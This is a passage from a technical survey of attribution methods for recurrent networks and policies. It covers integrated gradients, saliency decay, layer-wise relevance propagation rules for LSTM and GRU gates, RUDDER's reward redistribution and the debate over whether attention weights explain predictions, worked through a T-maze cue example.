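Their paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and they prove new versions from other sets of axioms. These proofs are useful only to readers who accept the axioms, and none of the axioms specifies how to divide credit between a gate and its signal.

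### How integrated gradients does on trained networks

The recent evidence comes from time-series networks rather than policies. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, trained a single-layer GRU to predict hospital deaths from patient records. They removed the 50 highest-scoring data points one at a time and added up the changes in the prediction. Integrated gradients did better on this measure, reaching 0.342 against 0.204 for the best existing method designed for time series. The time-series method did better when they removed the top 10% of points all at once and counted how many predictions changed. Jang and colleagues argue that integrated gradients gives high scores to strong evidence both for and against the prediction, so removing both kinds together barely changes the output.

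They also see two problems with the path from a zero reference. Scaling down a whole sequence preserves the relation between earlier and later values, so the method doesn't measure the effect of breaking that relation. The scaled-down sequences may also be unlike anything in the training data. For a T-maze agent, the halfway point is an episode in which the sign appears at half strength. Their variant, TIMING, keeps randomly chosen segments at their recorded values and scales down only the rest. It raised the measure from 0.342 to 0.366 on the patient records, a small gain given standard errors of 0.021, and from 0.752 to 1.578 on boiler data. However, TIMING gives up completeness, so its scores need not add up to the change in output.

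Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, used LSTMs that predict how many operating cycles an aircraft engine has left from 30 cycles of sensor readings. Setting the 20% of readings each method ranked highest to zero moved the prediction by 35.8 cycles with integrated gradients and 35.3 with occlusion. They give no figure for readings picked at random, so it is hard to judge either result. On two datasets with six operating conditions, occlusion moved the prediction clearly further than integrated gradients, by 61 cycles against 42 on one and 52 against 35 on the other.

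They also tested whether the rankings were stable. Slight noise in the readings hardly changed them, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Rankings from a second LSTM, trained from a different random seed, agreed much less with those from the first, with correlations of 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. This doesn't count against either method, because the two networks may rely on different readings, but an attribution for one trained network may not hold for a retrained copy.

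Results on text are less favourable. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison because two earlier studies had found it inferior on recurrent text networks. The method also requires a lot of computation, since each interpolated sequence needs its own forward and backward pass. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) still judges the computation worthwhile for clinical networks without attention, because of the method's faithfulness, but describes it as demanding for large patient populations.

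### What the memory carries, and when it was written

Gradients can also score the memory itself. Gradient times activation multiplies each entry of the cell state at step $t$ by the derivative of the action score with respect to that entry, and adds up the products:

$$G_t = \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial c_{t,j}}\, c_{t,j}.$$

In the cue example, the cell state at step $t$ is $0.757 \times 0.9^{t-1}$ and the derivative with respect to it is $0.9^{11-t}$, so $G_t$ is 0.264 at every step from the cue to the junction. The memory carries the whole decision down the corridor. $G_t$ measures what the memory holds at step $t$ that the action will use, regardless of when it was stored, so the constant value does not show that every corridor observation mattered.

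The same calculation works for the hidden state. In an LSTM, the backpropagated gradient for $c_t$ already includes the path through $h_t$, so adding the scores for $c_t$ and $h_t$ counts that path twice.

To find out when something entered memory, take differences between successive steps. If information travels only along the direct path, then

$$G_t - G_{t-1} = \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial c_{t,j}}\, i_{t,j}\, z_{t,j},$$

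which is the new content written at step $t$, weighted by its effect on the action. In the cue example, the difference is 0.264 at step 1 and 0 afterwards. In a trained LSTM, the paths through the gates add further terms, so differences between steps are only an approximate guide to the time of writing.

The differences also fail to show when an observation erases memory. Suppose an observation at step 5 lowers the forget gate to 0.1 for that step. The output falls from 0.264 to 0.029, and $G_t$ is 0.029 at every step from the cue onwards, including steps 1 to 4. The difference at step 5 is therefore 0, even though that observation removed nine tenths of what the agent remembered.

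Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, built word scores on the same idea. Unrolling the cell update writes the final cell state as a sum with one term for each input:

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{j=t+1}^{T} f_j\Big) \odot i_t \odot z_t.$$

One of their scores uses the raw change in the cell's content at each step, and a second also applies the later forget gates. In the cue example, the raw change is 0.757 at the cue and totals -0.493 over the corridor, which wrongly suggests that the empty observations were evidence for south. With the later gates included, the cue scores 0.264 and the corridor scores zero.

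Murdoch and Szlam used the scores to extract predictive phrases from trained LSTMs, then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier that only matched those phrases. On long restaurant reviews, the classifier was 86.5% accurate with phrases chosen by the memory score that accounts for later gates, 81.2% with those chosen by raw changes in memory and 65.0% with those chosen by gradient size. The LSTM itself was 95.3% accurate. On short film-review sentences, the two memory-based scores gave similar accuracies, 76.2% and 77.4%, and the gradient score gave 68.0%. Murdoch and Szlam attribute the wider gaps on restaurant reviews to length, because a longer text gives more chances to select an irrelevant word. These results are indirect evidence about faithfulness, since a phrase can predict the right answer even if the LSTM didn't use it.

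### Saliency that fades with time

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) tested whether saliency, the absolute value of the gradient, can identify important inputs early in a sequence. They generated sequences of random noise with 100 steps and 100 features per step. In a block of steps and features, which they call a box, they added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They trained an LSTM to tell the classes apart, and only the box contained information about the class.

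They scored each saliency map by its overlap with the input:

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)},$$

where $R_i$ is the saliency of input $i$. This is a harsh measure. The noise outside the box counts in the denominator, so even a perfect map scores well below 1, and a map with the right pattern but small values scores near 0 unless someone rescales it first.

| Steps with the box | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | With input-cell attention: accuracy | With input-cell attention: overlap |
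|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The LSTM's overlap is zero for both the early and the middle box, but for different reasons. With the early box, the network performed at chance because it had not learned to carry the information to the end, so the box's low saliency was faithful. With the middle box, the network was right 98.6% of the time, so it must have used the box. Yet its saliency map highlighted the last few steps, which contained only noise. Saturation is a likely cause, but the gradient could also be small at each input in the box because the box covers many inputs.

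Ismail and colleagues blame the forget gates, which shrink the gradient at every step. Their approximation overstates the decay because it also multiplies by the output gate and the slope of the tanh at each step, whereas along the cell state those two factors occur only once, at the last step. Decay from the forget gates alone also can't explain how the network could still read the middle box, because the gates shrink the stored content along with the gradient.

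In the cue example, a small score can be correct or misleading. After 100 corridor steps instead of 10, the final cell state is 0.00002 and the content's score is 0.00001. The agent no longer retains the sign, so the tiny score is correct. With the strong cue and 10 steps, the output is 0.345 but the content's score is only 0.010, which is misleading. We can tell the cases apart by replacing the early observation with its reference and measuring how far the action score moves. If it barely moves, the policy isn't using the observation. If it moves a lot while the gradient is near zero, the network is saturated, and integrated gradients can recover the missing credit. When a cue appears more than once, the test must replace all its copies together.

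Ismail and colleagues found the same failure in brain-imaging data. They trained networks to recognise which task a person was doing from a scan that ended with a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone performed at chance, yet more than 70% of the LSTM's top tenth of inputs by saliency came from that period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the inputs ranked highest for a network with input-cell attention lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM evidently relied on inputs that were not ranked highly by its own gradients.

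Their remedy, input-cell attention, adds a layer that gives the LSTM a few weighted mixtures of all the inputs so far at each step, instead of only the current input. The last step then has a short path to every earlier input, so the gradient no longer has to cross the whole recurrence. The attention has to be present at every step. When they added it only to the last 10 steps, saliency reached further back but still faded out.

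This remedy may not explain an existing policy, because it requires training a different network that may solve the task in another way. With the early box, the new network reached 100% accuracy while the LSTM was guessing, so the new network's attribution could not have described what the LSTM did. The new network also has to store every past observation, so it loses much of the compactness of a recurrent memory.

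## Relevance propagation through gates

Gradient times input gave the strong cue a score of 0.010 out of 0.345 because the tanh was almost flat at that point. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the value of the action score among the units that produced it, layer by layer back to the inputs, without using the slope. It works on a trained network without changing it and takes one forward and one backward pass. Gates are the hard part because LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies, and the multiplication doesn't determine that rule.

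### The backward pass

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended LRP from feed-forward networks to LSTMs and GRUs. For an LSTM policy, the procedure is:

1. Set the relevance of the action score to its own value. For a logit difference, treat the two logits as a single linear unit whose weights are the difference between the two actions' weights.
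2. At a linear layer, where unit $j$ computes $n_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$ from the values $a_i$ below it, divide the relevance in proportion to the terms of the sum. This is the epsilon rule:
$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{n_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(n_j)}\, R_j.$$
3. At a tanh or sigmoid, pass the relevance through unchanged.
4. At the cell-state sum, divide the relevance in proportion to the two terms:
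$$R(i_t \odot z_t) = \frac{i_t \odot z_t}{c_t}\, R(c_t), \qquad R(f_t \odot c_{t-1}) = \frac{f_t \odot c_{t-1}}{c_t}\, R(c_t).$$
5. At each product of a gate and a signal, divide the relevance by a product rule.
6. Move to the previous time step with the relevance that $c_{t-1}$ and $h_{t-1}$ have received, and repeat until every observation and the starting state have a score.

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominators away from zero, and implementations also add it at the cell-state sum. As a term in a linear layer, the bias $b_j$ receives a share of the relevance, which is not propagated further. The input scores therefore add up to the action score minus what the biases and $\epsilon$ absorb. Arras and colleagues also offer a version that spreads each bias's share equally over the layer's inputs. This restores the total but credits the inputs with the biases' contribution.

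In the cue example, the relevance starts at 0.264. The ten corridor steps add nothing to the cell, so each step passes the full 0.264 back to the previous cell state (the fixed forget factor of 0.9 counts as a weight). All of it reaches the product of the input gate and the signal at step 1.

Conflicting evidence illustrates the sum rule. If a weaker cue pointing south, with $s=-0.5$ and $m=1$, appears at step 6, the two cues nearly cancel and the final cell state is -0.007. Without a stabiliser, the content written at step 1 receives a relevance of 0.264 and the content written at step 6 receives -0.271, which is exactly what each would have produced alone. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the value Arras and colleagues used on text, the scores shrink to 0.142 and -0.147. This happens because the cell state is so close to zero after the cancellation that even a small constant matters, and the loss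 compounds at every later step. For a policy with a long memory, it is worth checking how much relevance has been lost before interpreting the scores.

### Four rules for a product

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, a later chapter by Arras and colleagues, gives four product rules. Here $g$ is the value of the gate, $v$ is the value of the signal and $R$ is the relevance of their product. In the cue example, $g = 0.993$ and $v = 0.762$.

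| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Content $s$ | Marker $m$ | Gate's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R$ | 0.264 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional | $\frac{g}{g+v}R$ | $\frac{v}{g+v}R$ | 0.114 | 0.299 | -0.149 |
| Absolute | $\frac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert v\rvert}R$ | $\frac{\lvert v\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert v\rvert}R$ | 0.114 | 0.299 | -0.149 |
| Half | $\frac{1}{2}R$ | $\frac{1}{2}R$ | 0.132 | 0.264 | -0.132 |

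Under the half rule, the gate receives 0.132, but the marker receives 0.264. The gate computes $10m - 5$, so the marker's term is 10, the bias is -5 and their sum is 5. The epsilon rule therefore gives the marker 10/5 of the gate's relevance and the bias -5/5. The content and the marker then total 0.396, which is 1.5 times the action score. Adding the bias's share to the marker's gives both inputs 0.132, close to their Shapley values of 0.133 and 0.131.

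This gets much worse when a gate is about half open. With a faint marker, $m = 0.51$, the gate's terms are 5.1 and -5, which add up to 0.1. The final cell state is 0.139, and the half rule gives the marker 3.55 and the bias -3.49. Any rule that sends relevance into a gate has this problem, because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so the rule can end up dividing a sizeable relevance among terms that sum to almost zero.

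The proportional rule also fails on negative signals. For the south cue, with $s = -1$, the signal is -0.762 and the denominator $g + v$ is only 0.232. The content gets +0.867 and the marker -2.262 for a final cell state of -0.264, so the rule scores the south cue as strong evidence for north. Arras and colleagues had to raise this rule's stabiliser from 0.001 to 0.2 to keep it numerically stable on text. The absolute rule avoids both the sign error and the small denominator.

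### The case for giving the gate nothing

The formal argument for signal-take-all comes from deep Taylor decomposition. This framework treats the relevance of a unit as a function of the units below it, expands the function around a point where it equals zero, and gives each lower unit its first-order term. With $n_g$ and $n_v$ as the inputs to the sigmoid and the tanh, Arras and colleagues model the relevance of the product as $k\,\sigma(n_g)\tanh(n_v)$, where $k$ is a constant. Expanding around a point $(\tilde n_g, \tilde n_v)$ gives

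$$R_g = k\,\sigma'(\tilde n_g)\tanh(\tilde n_v)(n_g - \tilde n_g), \qquad R_v = k\,\sigma(\tilde n_g)\tanh'(\tilde n_v)(n_v - \tilde n_v).$$

A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the function is zero only where $\tilde n_v = 0$. The tanh is zero there, so the gate's term vanishes. The nearest such point leaves the gate unchanged and sets only the signal to zero.

The signal's term doesn't exactly match the relevance it should account for. In the cue example it is 0.346 instead of 0.264, because the expansion uses the tanh's slope at zero, which is 1, while the tanh flattens away from zero. Arras and colleagues note that the match is exact if the LSTM replaces the tanh with the identity or a ReLU (a unit that passes positive values and blocks negative ones).

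The argument in effect uses the blank cue as its reference, so only the content gets credit. This choice also depends on a technicality. Setting the marker to 0 reduces the output to 0.002, which is practically zero, but that input doesn't qualify as a reference under the framework.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, instead expand a product of two positive factors around a point where both have the same small value. As that value goes to zero, the relative shares become $g/(g+v)$ and $v/(g+v)$, which is the proportional rule. They prefer a version that first rescales both factors to lie between 0 and 1. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore supports signal-take-all only if one has already chosen to hold the gate fixed.

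### Are gates only control?

The informal defence of signal-take-all is that gates control information but are not information themselves. Arras and colleagues add that the rule still accounts for the gate's value, because the gate has already scaled the signal in the forward pass, and a smaller product gets a smaller share of the relevance at the cell-state sum.

If an agent reads two equally strong signs but its input gate is only half open for one of them, that sign gets about half as much credit as the other. But all the credit goes to content that came through the gate, and none to the observation that opened it. When the marker and the content arrive in the same time step, as in the cue example, adding up that step's scores hides the problem, because step 1 gets 0.264 either way.

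The problem appears when they arrive separately. Suppose a light at step 1 indicates that the sign at step 2 is genuine, and the input gate opens at step 2 only if the light was on. Without the light, the agent would store nothing and have no preference at the junction. Signal-take-all gives the sign all the credit and the light none. The rule gives no credit to any observation that only determines whether the agent stores something else, however much the action depends on it.

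Erased evidence is even harder for LRP to attribute. In the earlier example, an observation at step 5 lowered the forget gate from 0.9 to 0.1 for one step, which cut the final cell state from 0.264 to 0.029. Signal-take-all gives the remaining 0.029 to the cue and nothing to the observation that removed the other 0.234. The half rule gives that observation a score with the wrong sign. If the gate has a bias of 2.2 and the observation contributes -4.4, the observation gets +0.029, which makes it look like support for north. LRP distributes only the value that remains in the output, so it doesn't account for what an observation removed. Replacing the observation with its reference and running the network again shows the loss directly.

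Using the half rule at forget gates has another drawback. In a full LSTM, the forget gate is a unit like any other, so the rule would assign it half of the memory's relevance at every step. After ten corridor steps, 1/1024 of the relevance would reach the cue, and the rest would go to the biases and uneventful observations that kept the gate open.

Training doesn't force gates only to control how much of the signal passes, and there is some evidence that they also carry information themselves. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single memory cell to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence, and signal-take-all recovered the numbers almost perfectly. Its results got worse when they gave the LSTM more cells. They suspect that the larger networks also stored the numbers in their gates, and say that the same can happen on addition when all the numbers are positive.

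Still, signal-take-all clearly beat the other three rules in their tests on standard LSTMs. I think it is the best of the four for finding the content behind an action, though the action may still depend on an observation to which it assigns zero relevance.

### The same steps in a GRU

In a GRU, the relevance of $h_t$ divides directly between the old state and the candidate:

$$R\big((1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1}\big) = \frac{(1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1}}{h_t}\,R(h_t), \qquad R(u_t \odot \tilde h_t) = \frac{u_t \odot \tilde h_t}{h_t}\,R(h_t).$$

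Each term is the product of a signal and a gate, either $u_t$ or $1 - u_t$. Signal-take-all assigns no relevance to these gates, so the old state and the candidate receive all the relevance of their terms. The candidate's relevance passes unchanged through its tanh to the sum $W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b$, where the epsilon rule divides it among the current observation, the reset product and the bias. All of the reset product's relevance goes to $h_{t-1}$ and none to the reset gate. The previous hidden state therefore receives relevance both directly and through the candidate, and the two amounts must be added before moving back another step.

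The blind spot for erasure matters more in a GRU, because a GRU erases whenever it writes. Take a GRU version of the cue cell, with update gate $\sigma(10m - 5)$ and candidate $\tanh(s)$. After the cue and ten corridor steps, its state is 0.707, and signal-take-all assigns all of it to the cue's content. If a blank but marked reading appears at step 6, with $s = 0$ and $m = 1$, the update gate opens and replaces 99.3% of the memory with zero, leaving a final state of 0.005. Signal-take-all still assigns all of this to the cue, and assigns no relevance to the reading that erased the memory.

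### When LRP equals gradient times input

In a network built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, LRP without a stabiliser gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input. At a nonlinearity, the gradient is multiplied by the local slope $f'(n)$, while passing relevance through unchanged amounts to multiplying by the average slope from zero, $f(n)/n$. For a ReLU, both slopes are 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several values, and both the gradient and the relevance go to that value.

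Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, point out this equivalence and note that, of the text classifiers they tested, only the convolutional networks meet the condition. On those networks, the rates at which the two methods put the most relevant word in the right place matched to two decimals in all three tests.

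LSTMs fall outside the condition for two reasons. A tanh flattens, so its local and average slopes come apart:

| Cue content | Local slope of tanh | Average slope from zero | Gradient times input for $s$ | LRP for $s$, signal-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 1$ | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.145 | 0.264 |
| $s = 3$ | 0.010 | 0.332 | 0.010 | 0.345 |

LRP correctly gives the stronger cue the higher score. Gradient times input can also count the same product twice, because a gradient flows back through both the gate and the signal. Signal-take-all instead treats the gate as a fixed weight that differs from step to step, and Poerner and colleagues implement it this way.

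This means we can also compute the relevance scores by holding all the gates constant in the backward pass, replacing the slope of each tanh with its average slope, and multiplying the resulting gradient by the input. Without a stabiliser, these scores match those from the six steps above.

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu proposed in 2018, works forwards instead. According to *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, by Arras and colleagues, it linearises the activation functions so that it can carry two parts through the LSTM, one from a chosen observation or stretch of observations and one from everything else. The final hidden state is $h_T = \beta_T + \gamma_T$, and the chosen part's score is $w^\top \beta_T$, where $w$ holds the output weights. Scoring a whole stretch at once is useful when several readings matter together. However, scoring each time step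 separately takes one forward pass per step, so a 1,000-step episode needs around 1,000 passes through the LSTM instead of two. Arras and colleagues also say that it isn't clear how to compute the decomposition for other recurrent architectures.

### RUDDER: attributing a predicted return

Reinforcement learning mainly uses these ideas to train agents. When a reward arrives long after the action that caused it, the agent has trouble learning which action to repeat. To address this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues' method, RUDDER, trains an LSTM on completed episodes to predict the return, the total reward of the episode, from the sequence of states and actions. It then attributes the prediction to the individual steps and gives each step its contribution as an immediate reward. The agent, a separate learner, trains on these rewards.

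Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing reward within an episode doesn't change which policies are optimal, as long as the episode's total reward stays the same. They preserve the total by adding a correction at the end of the episode, equal to the true return minus the reward already given. A poor attribution can still slow or disturb learning.

They also work out what the ideal redistribution would be. Let $q(s_t, a_t)$ be the expected return after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The expected reward for a step should be the change in this quantity:

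$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}] = q(s_t, a_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

Each action is then rewarded immediately for how much it raised the expected return. The expected future reward is always zero, so the agent only has to average the immediate rewards.

The formula suggests an attribution method that needs no product rule. If the LSTM predicts the final return at every step, a step's contribution is the prediction at that step minus the prediction at the previous one. In the moneybag game, coins count only after the agent has picked up the moneybag. If an agent with the moneybag collects three coins on average, the prediction rises by about 3 at the pickup, and later coins change it only if there are more or fewer than expected. The moneybag gets full credit, although signal-take-all would give it none.

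Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered integrated gradients and LRP, but preferred the differences because the other two methods make the reward for a step depend on what happens later in the episode, which makes it noisier. They used differences in their three main artificial tasks and on Atari games, and LRP only in an additional task where an agent must alternate between charging and discharging.

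They also ran into a problem that affects attribution in general. If the final state records what the agent has earned, for example as a coin count on the screen, the LSTM can predict the return from that state without using the actions that caused it. They call this explaining away, and fix it by feeding the LSTM the change between consecutive state-action pairs instead of the states themselves. A recurrent policy with a map or a score on its screen may have the same problem, since an attribution may highlight the latest display instead of the event that changed it.

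In one artificial task, the right first two moves on a grid give a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end of the episode, while any other moves give 50 immediately and nothing later. With a delay of 6 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,000 episodes to learn the right moves, and Q(λ), a standard learning method, needed 14,700. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,100 episodes, the best competing method, a form of reward shaping, needed 36,000, and Q(λ) needed 187,000.

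The results on 52 Atari games were much closer. Adding RUDDER to a standard training algorithm sped up learning on 32 games and slowed it on 20. It raised final scores on 29 games and lowered them on 23. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report the largest gains on games with long delays, where the method should help. These experiments used differences of predictions, so they provide little evidence about whether LRP is faithful.

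### An LSTM built for relevance propagation

Both groups also changed the LSTM itself so that relevance would have an easier path through it.

| Change to the LSTM | Trouble it avoids |
|---|---|
| The forget gate is fixed at 1 | Older inputs lose relevance at every step, and later inputs can erase them |
| The cell input uses a sigmoid instead of a tanh | Positive and negative contributions cancel in memory |
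| The cell input reads only the current observation | Relevance leaks from the cell input into earlier hidden states |
| The gates read only the previous hidden state | The current observation acts through a gate as well as through the signal |
| The output gate is gone (in one version) | Later inputs can hide stored content and reveal it again |

Since the cell input is now always positive, memory can only grow. Negative biases on the cell input and the input gate keep it from growing at every uneventful step.

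With these changes, the cell state is a plain sum, $c_T = \sum_t i_t \odot z_t$, and signal-take-all gives each cell input its share of that sum:

$$R(z_t) = \frac{i_t \odot z_t}{\sum_\tau i_\tau \odot z_\tau}\, R(c_T).$$

An input from 500 steps ago receives as much relevance as one from the last step if it added the same amount to the cell. Contributions don't cancel, so the denominators stay well away from zero once the cell has stored something.

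The altered LSTM has a less flexible memory. One cell can no longer hold a positive value for north and a negative value for south, so the T-maze takes two cells. A cell that can't erase is also poorly suited to a chain of T-mazes, where each cue should replace the one before it. Arras and colleagues expect the altered LSTM to need more cells in practice and leave the study of its capabilities to future work. As with input-cell attention, the altered network can't be used to explain an existing policy.

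The gate problem remains after the changes because the input gate still receives the hidden state, which depends on earlier observations. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use its gates even though they receive no relevance, and that this can make the scores inconsistent.

The moneybag experiment shows this happening. Arras and colleagues used the version with no forget or output gate. At each step the network received four binary features, one each for having the moneybag, collecting a coin, choosing left, and choosing right. After training the network, they compared product rules at the input gate.

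Signal-take-all assigned relevance to the coins collected after the moneybag but not to the moneybag itself. The proportional and half rules also assigned relevance to the moneybag and the moves that led to it. Coins collected before the moneybag correctly received none, because they earned nothing. Some relevance was also lost in the gates, particularly at the input gate of the first step.

In an idealised episode with two counted coins and a return of 2, signal-take-all gives each coin a relevance of 1. The half rule gives each coin 0.5 and sends the remaining 1 into the input gates, and from there to the memory of the moneybag, apart from what the biases absorb or add. Shapley values would give the moneybag 1 and each coin 0.5, so the half rule roughly matches them here.

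Arras and colleagues show the result on individual episodes. They don't report relevance averaged over many episodes, and they didn't train an agent on the redistributed reward. Their examples show that the choice of rule can hide an event completely, but not how often this happens.

### From return predictors to policies

RUDDER and the moneybag experiment explain a network's predicted returns, not a policy's actions. The network receives the agent's actions as inputs, so its attributions can't show why the agent chose them. In RUDDER's Atari experiments, the policy isn't recurrent. It processes four stacked frames with a few feed-forward layers, and the LSTM is in a separate network. The remaining evidence for the LRP rules comes from text classifiers and arithmetic tasks.

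The method of differences doesn't transfer easily to policies either. A return predictor predicts the same quantity at every step, so its successive predictions are comparable. But a policy's logits at step 5 are for the action at step 5, so subtracting them from the logits at the junction doesn't show what the observations in between contributed to the turn.

LRP transfers to recurrent policies because it needs only the unrolled network and an action score. Given how the rules fail, I would run it twice from the same action score, once with signal-take-all at every gate and once with the half rule at the input gates only. Limiting the half rule to the input gates keeps the forget gates from absorbing the relevance. An observation whose relevance is near zero in the first run but large in the second probably acts through a gate. The size and sign of its relevance in the second run aren't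 reliable, so I would then replace the observation with its reference and check whether the action changes.

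## Reading attention weights as an explanation

A policy with an attention layer computes attention weights each time it acts, so they can be read as an attribution without a backward pass. Whether they accurately explain the action depends on what the stored vectors contain and what the network does with their weighted sum.

### What a weight leaves out

Suppose the action score is a linear readout of the attention layer's output, with output weights $w$:

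$$y = w^\top \sum_i \alpha_i v_i = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(w^\top v_i).$$

Each stored vector's contribution to the score is its attention weight multiplied by $w^\top v_i$, so a vector with a small weight can still contribute the most. For example, if the score is north minus south and two stored vectors have $w^\top v_1 = 0.2$ and $w^\top v_2 = -5$, attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give contributions of 0.18 and -0.5. The total is -0.32, so the policy turns south because of the second vector, which received only a tenth of the attention.

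Most policies also have layers between the attention output and the action, and those layers can discard part of that output. For instance, the robot that waits before grasping may attend to a cue only to keep it in memory for later steps.

### Attention over recurrent states

Hidden states already mix several inputs, and two steps are enough to show how much this matters when a policy attends over them. Let $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = 0.8\,h_1 + 0.2\,x_2$, and let the attention weights be 0.1 and 0.9. The output is

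$$0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,(0.8\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_2) = 0.82\,x_1 + 0.18\,x_2.$$

Step 2 receives 90% of the attention, but if the two inputs are equal, 82% of the output comes from the input at step 1. For a longer linear recurrence, with the attention weights held fixed, the coefficient of input $k$ is $\sum_{t \ge k} \alpha_t\, \partial h_t / \partial x_k$. This sums the attention weights on the states from step $k$ onward, each multiplied by how strongly that state depends on input $k$.

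The mixing also makes the output less sensitive to the attention weights. Swapping the two weights changes the output to $0.98\,x_1 + 0.02\,x_2$. If both inputs are 1, the output is 1 before and after the swap. If the first input is a cue of 1 and the second is an empty corridor reading of 0, the output rises only from 0.82 to 0.98, even though the swap reverses the heatmap.

Most of the text classifiers in the research below use a BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs that read the text in opposite directions. Each BiLSTM state can contain information from every word, whereas a policy's hidden state contains nothing from later steps. This makes attention weights even harder to assign to single inputs in these classifiers than in a policy.

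### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained BiLSTMs with one attention layer on text classification, question answering and natural language inference. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should rank words roughly as other importance measures do, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

They compared the ranking of words by attention with two others, one from gradients and one from leaving out each word in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. A value of 0.40 means that, ignoring ties, two rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order. For contrast, they also trained networks with an averaging encoder, where each stored vector depends on a single word.

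| Task | BiLSTM: attention and gradients | Averaging encoder: attention and gradients | BiLSTM: attention and leaving words out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film-review sentences (negative) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Long film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Questions needing two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Agreement is much better when the encoder doesn't mix words, as expected from the two-step example. Jain and Wallace suspected that the disagreement came from computing attention on mixed states and then displaying it over the original words.

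In their next experiment, they kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. The predictions often barely changed, even when the original weights had concentrated on a few words. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output only slightly (by at most 0.01 on classification tasks). In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the network's score was 0.01 both times. Diabetes diagnosis from hospital notes was an exception. A few words in those notes are near-certain signs of the disease, and changing the attention on a positive case did change the prediction.

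The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because gradients are not ground truth, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. Other attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5, using a measure that usually gives higher values than Kendall's $\tau$. In Jain and Wallace's own networks, however, the correlation between gradients and leaving words out was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation of either with attention. Irrelevant words could add noise to all these rankings, but that wouldn't explain why attention agreed less with the other two than they did with each other.

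Another objection is that Jain and Wallace set the alternative weights by hand, and the trained attention layer might never produce them. The experiment therefore shows that the prediction doesn't require the original weights, but those weights could still describe how the network read its states when it made the prediction.

Also in 2019, Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero and checked whether the decision changed. According to Bastings and Filippova's summary, the weights often failed to identify the stored vectors that mattered most. This test is more direct than comparing rankings. It also measures the importance of the stored vectors themselves, so the failure can't be explained by each vector mixing information from several words.

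Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that the existence of other explanations does not refute the first one, and proposed four tests of whether attention is informative in a given model:

1. Replace the learned weights with equal ones. If the model performs as well, the task doesn't need attention and its weights aren't worth interpreting.
2. Retrain with different random seeds to see how much the weights vary anyway.
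3. Freeze the learned weights and use them in a simpler network without recurrence. If they help there, they carry information about individual words.
4. Train a whole second network to copy the first one's predictions while attending differently.

In the fourth test, the second network minimises the difference in predictions minus $\lambda$ times the difference in attention. Later researchers read its results in opposite ways. Bastings and Filippova take the alternative weights it found as a sign that attention isn't always faithful. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, report that training seldom produced such weights even when the objective favoured them, which is evidence in favour of attention. They also doubt that the test can settle much. The second network has to copy the first one's mistakes, which probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the data, and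 without knowing which words matter, nobody can tell whether a different set of weights is wrong or another valid explanation.

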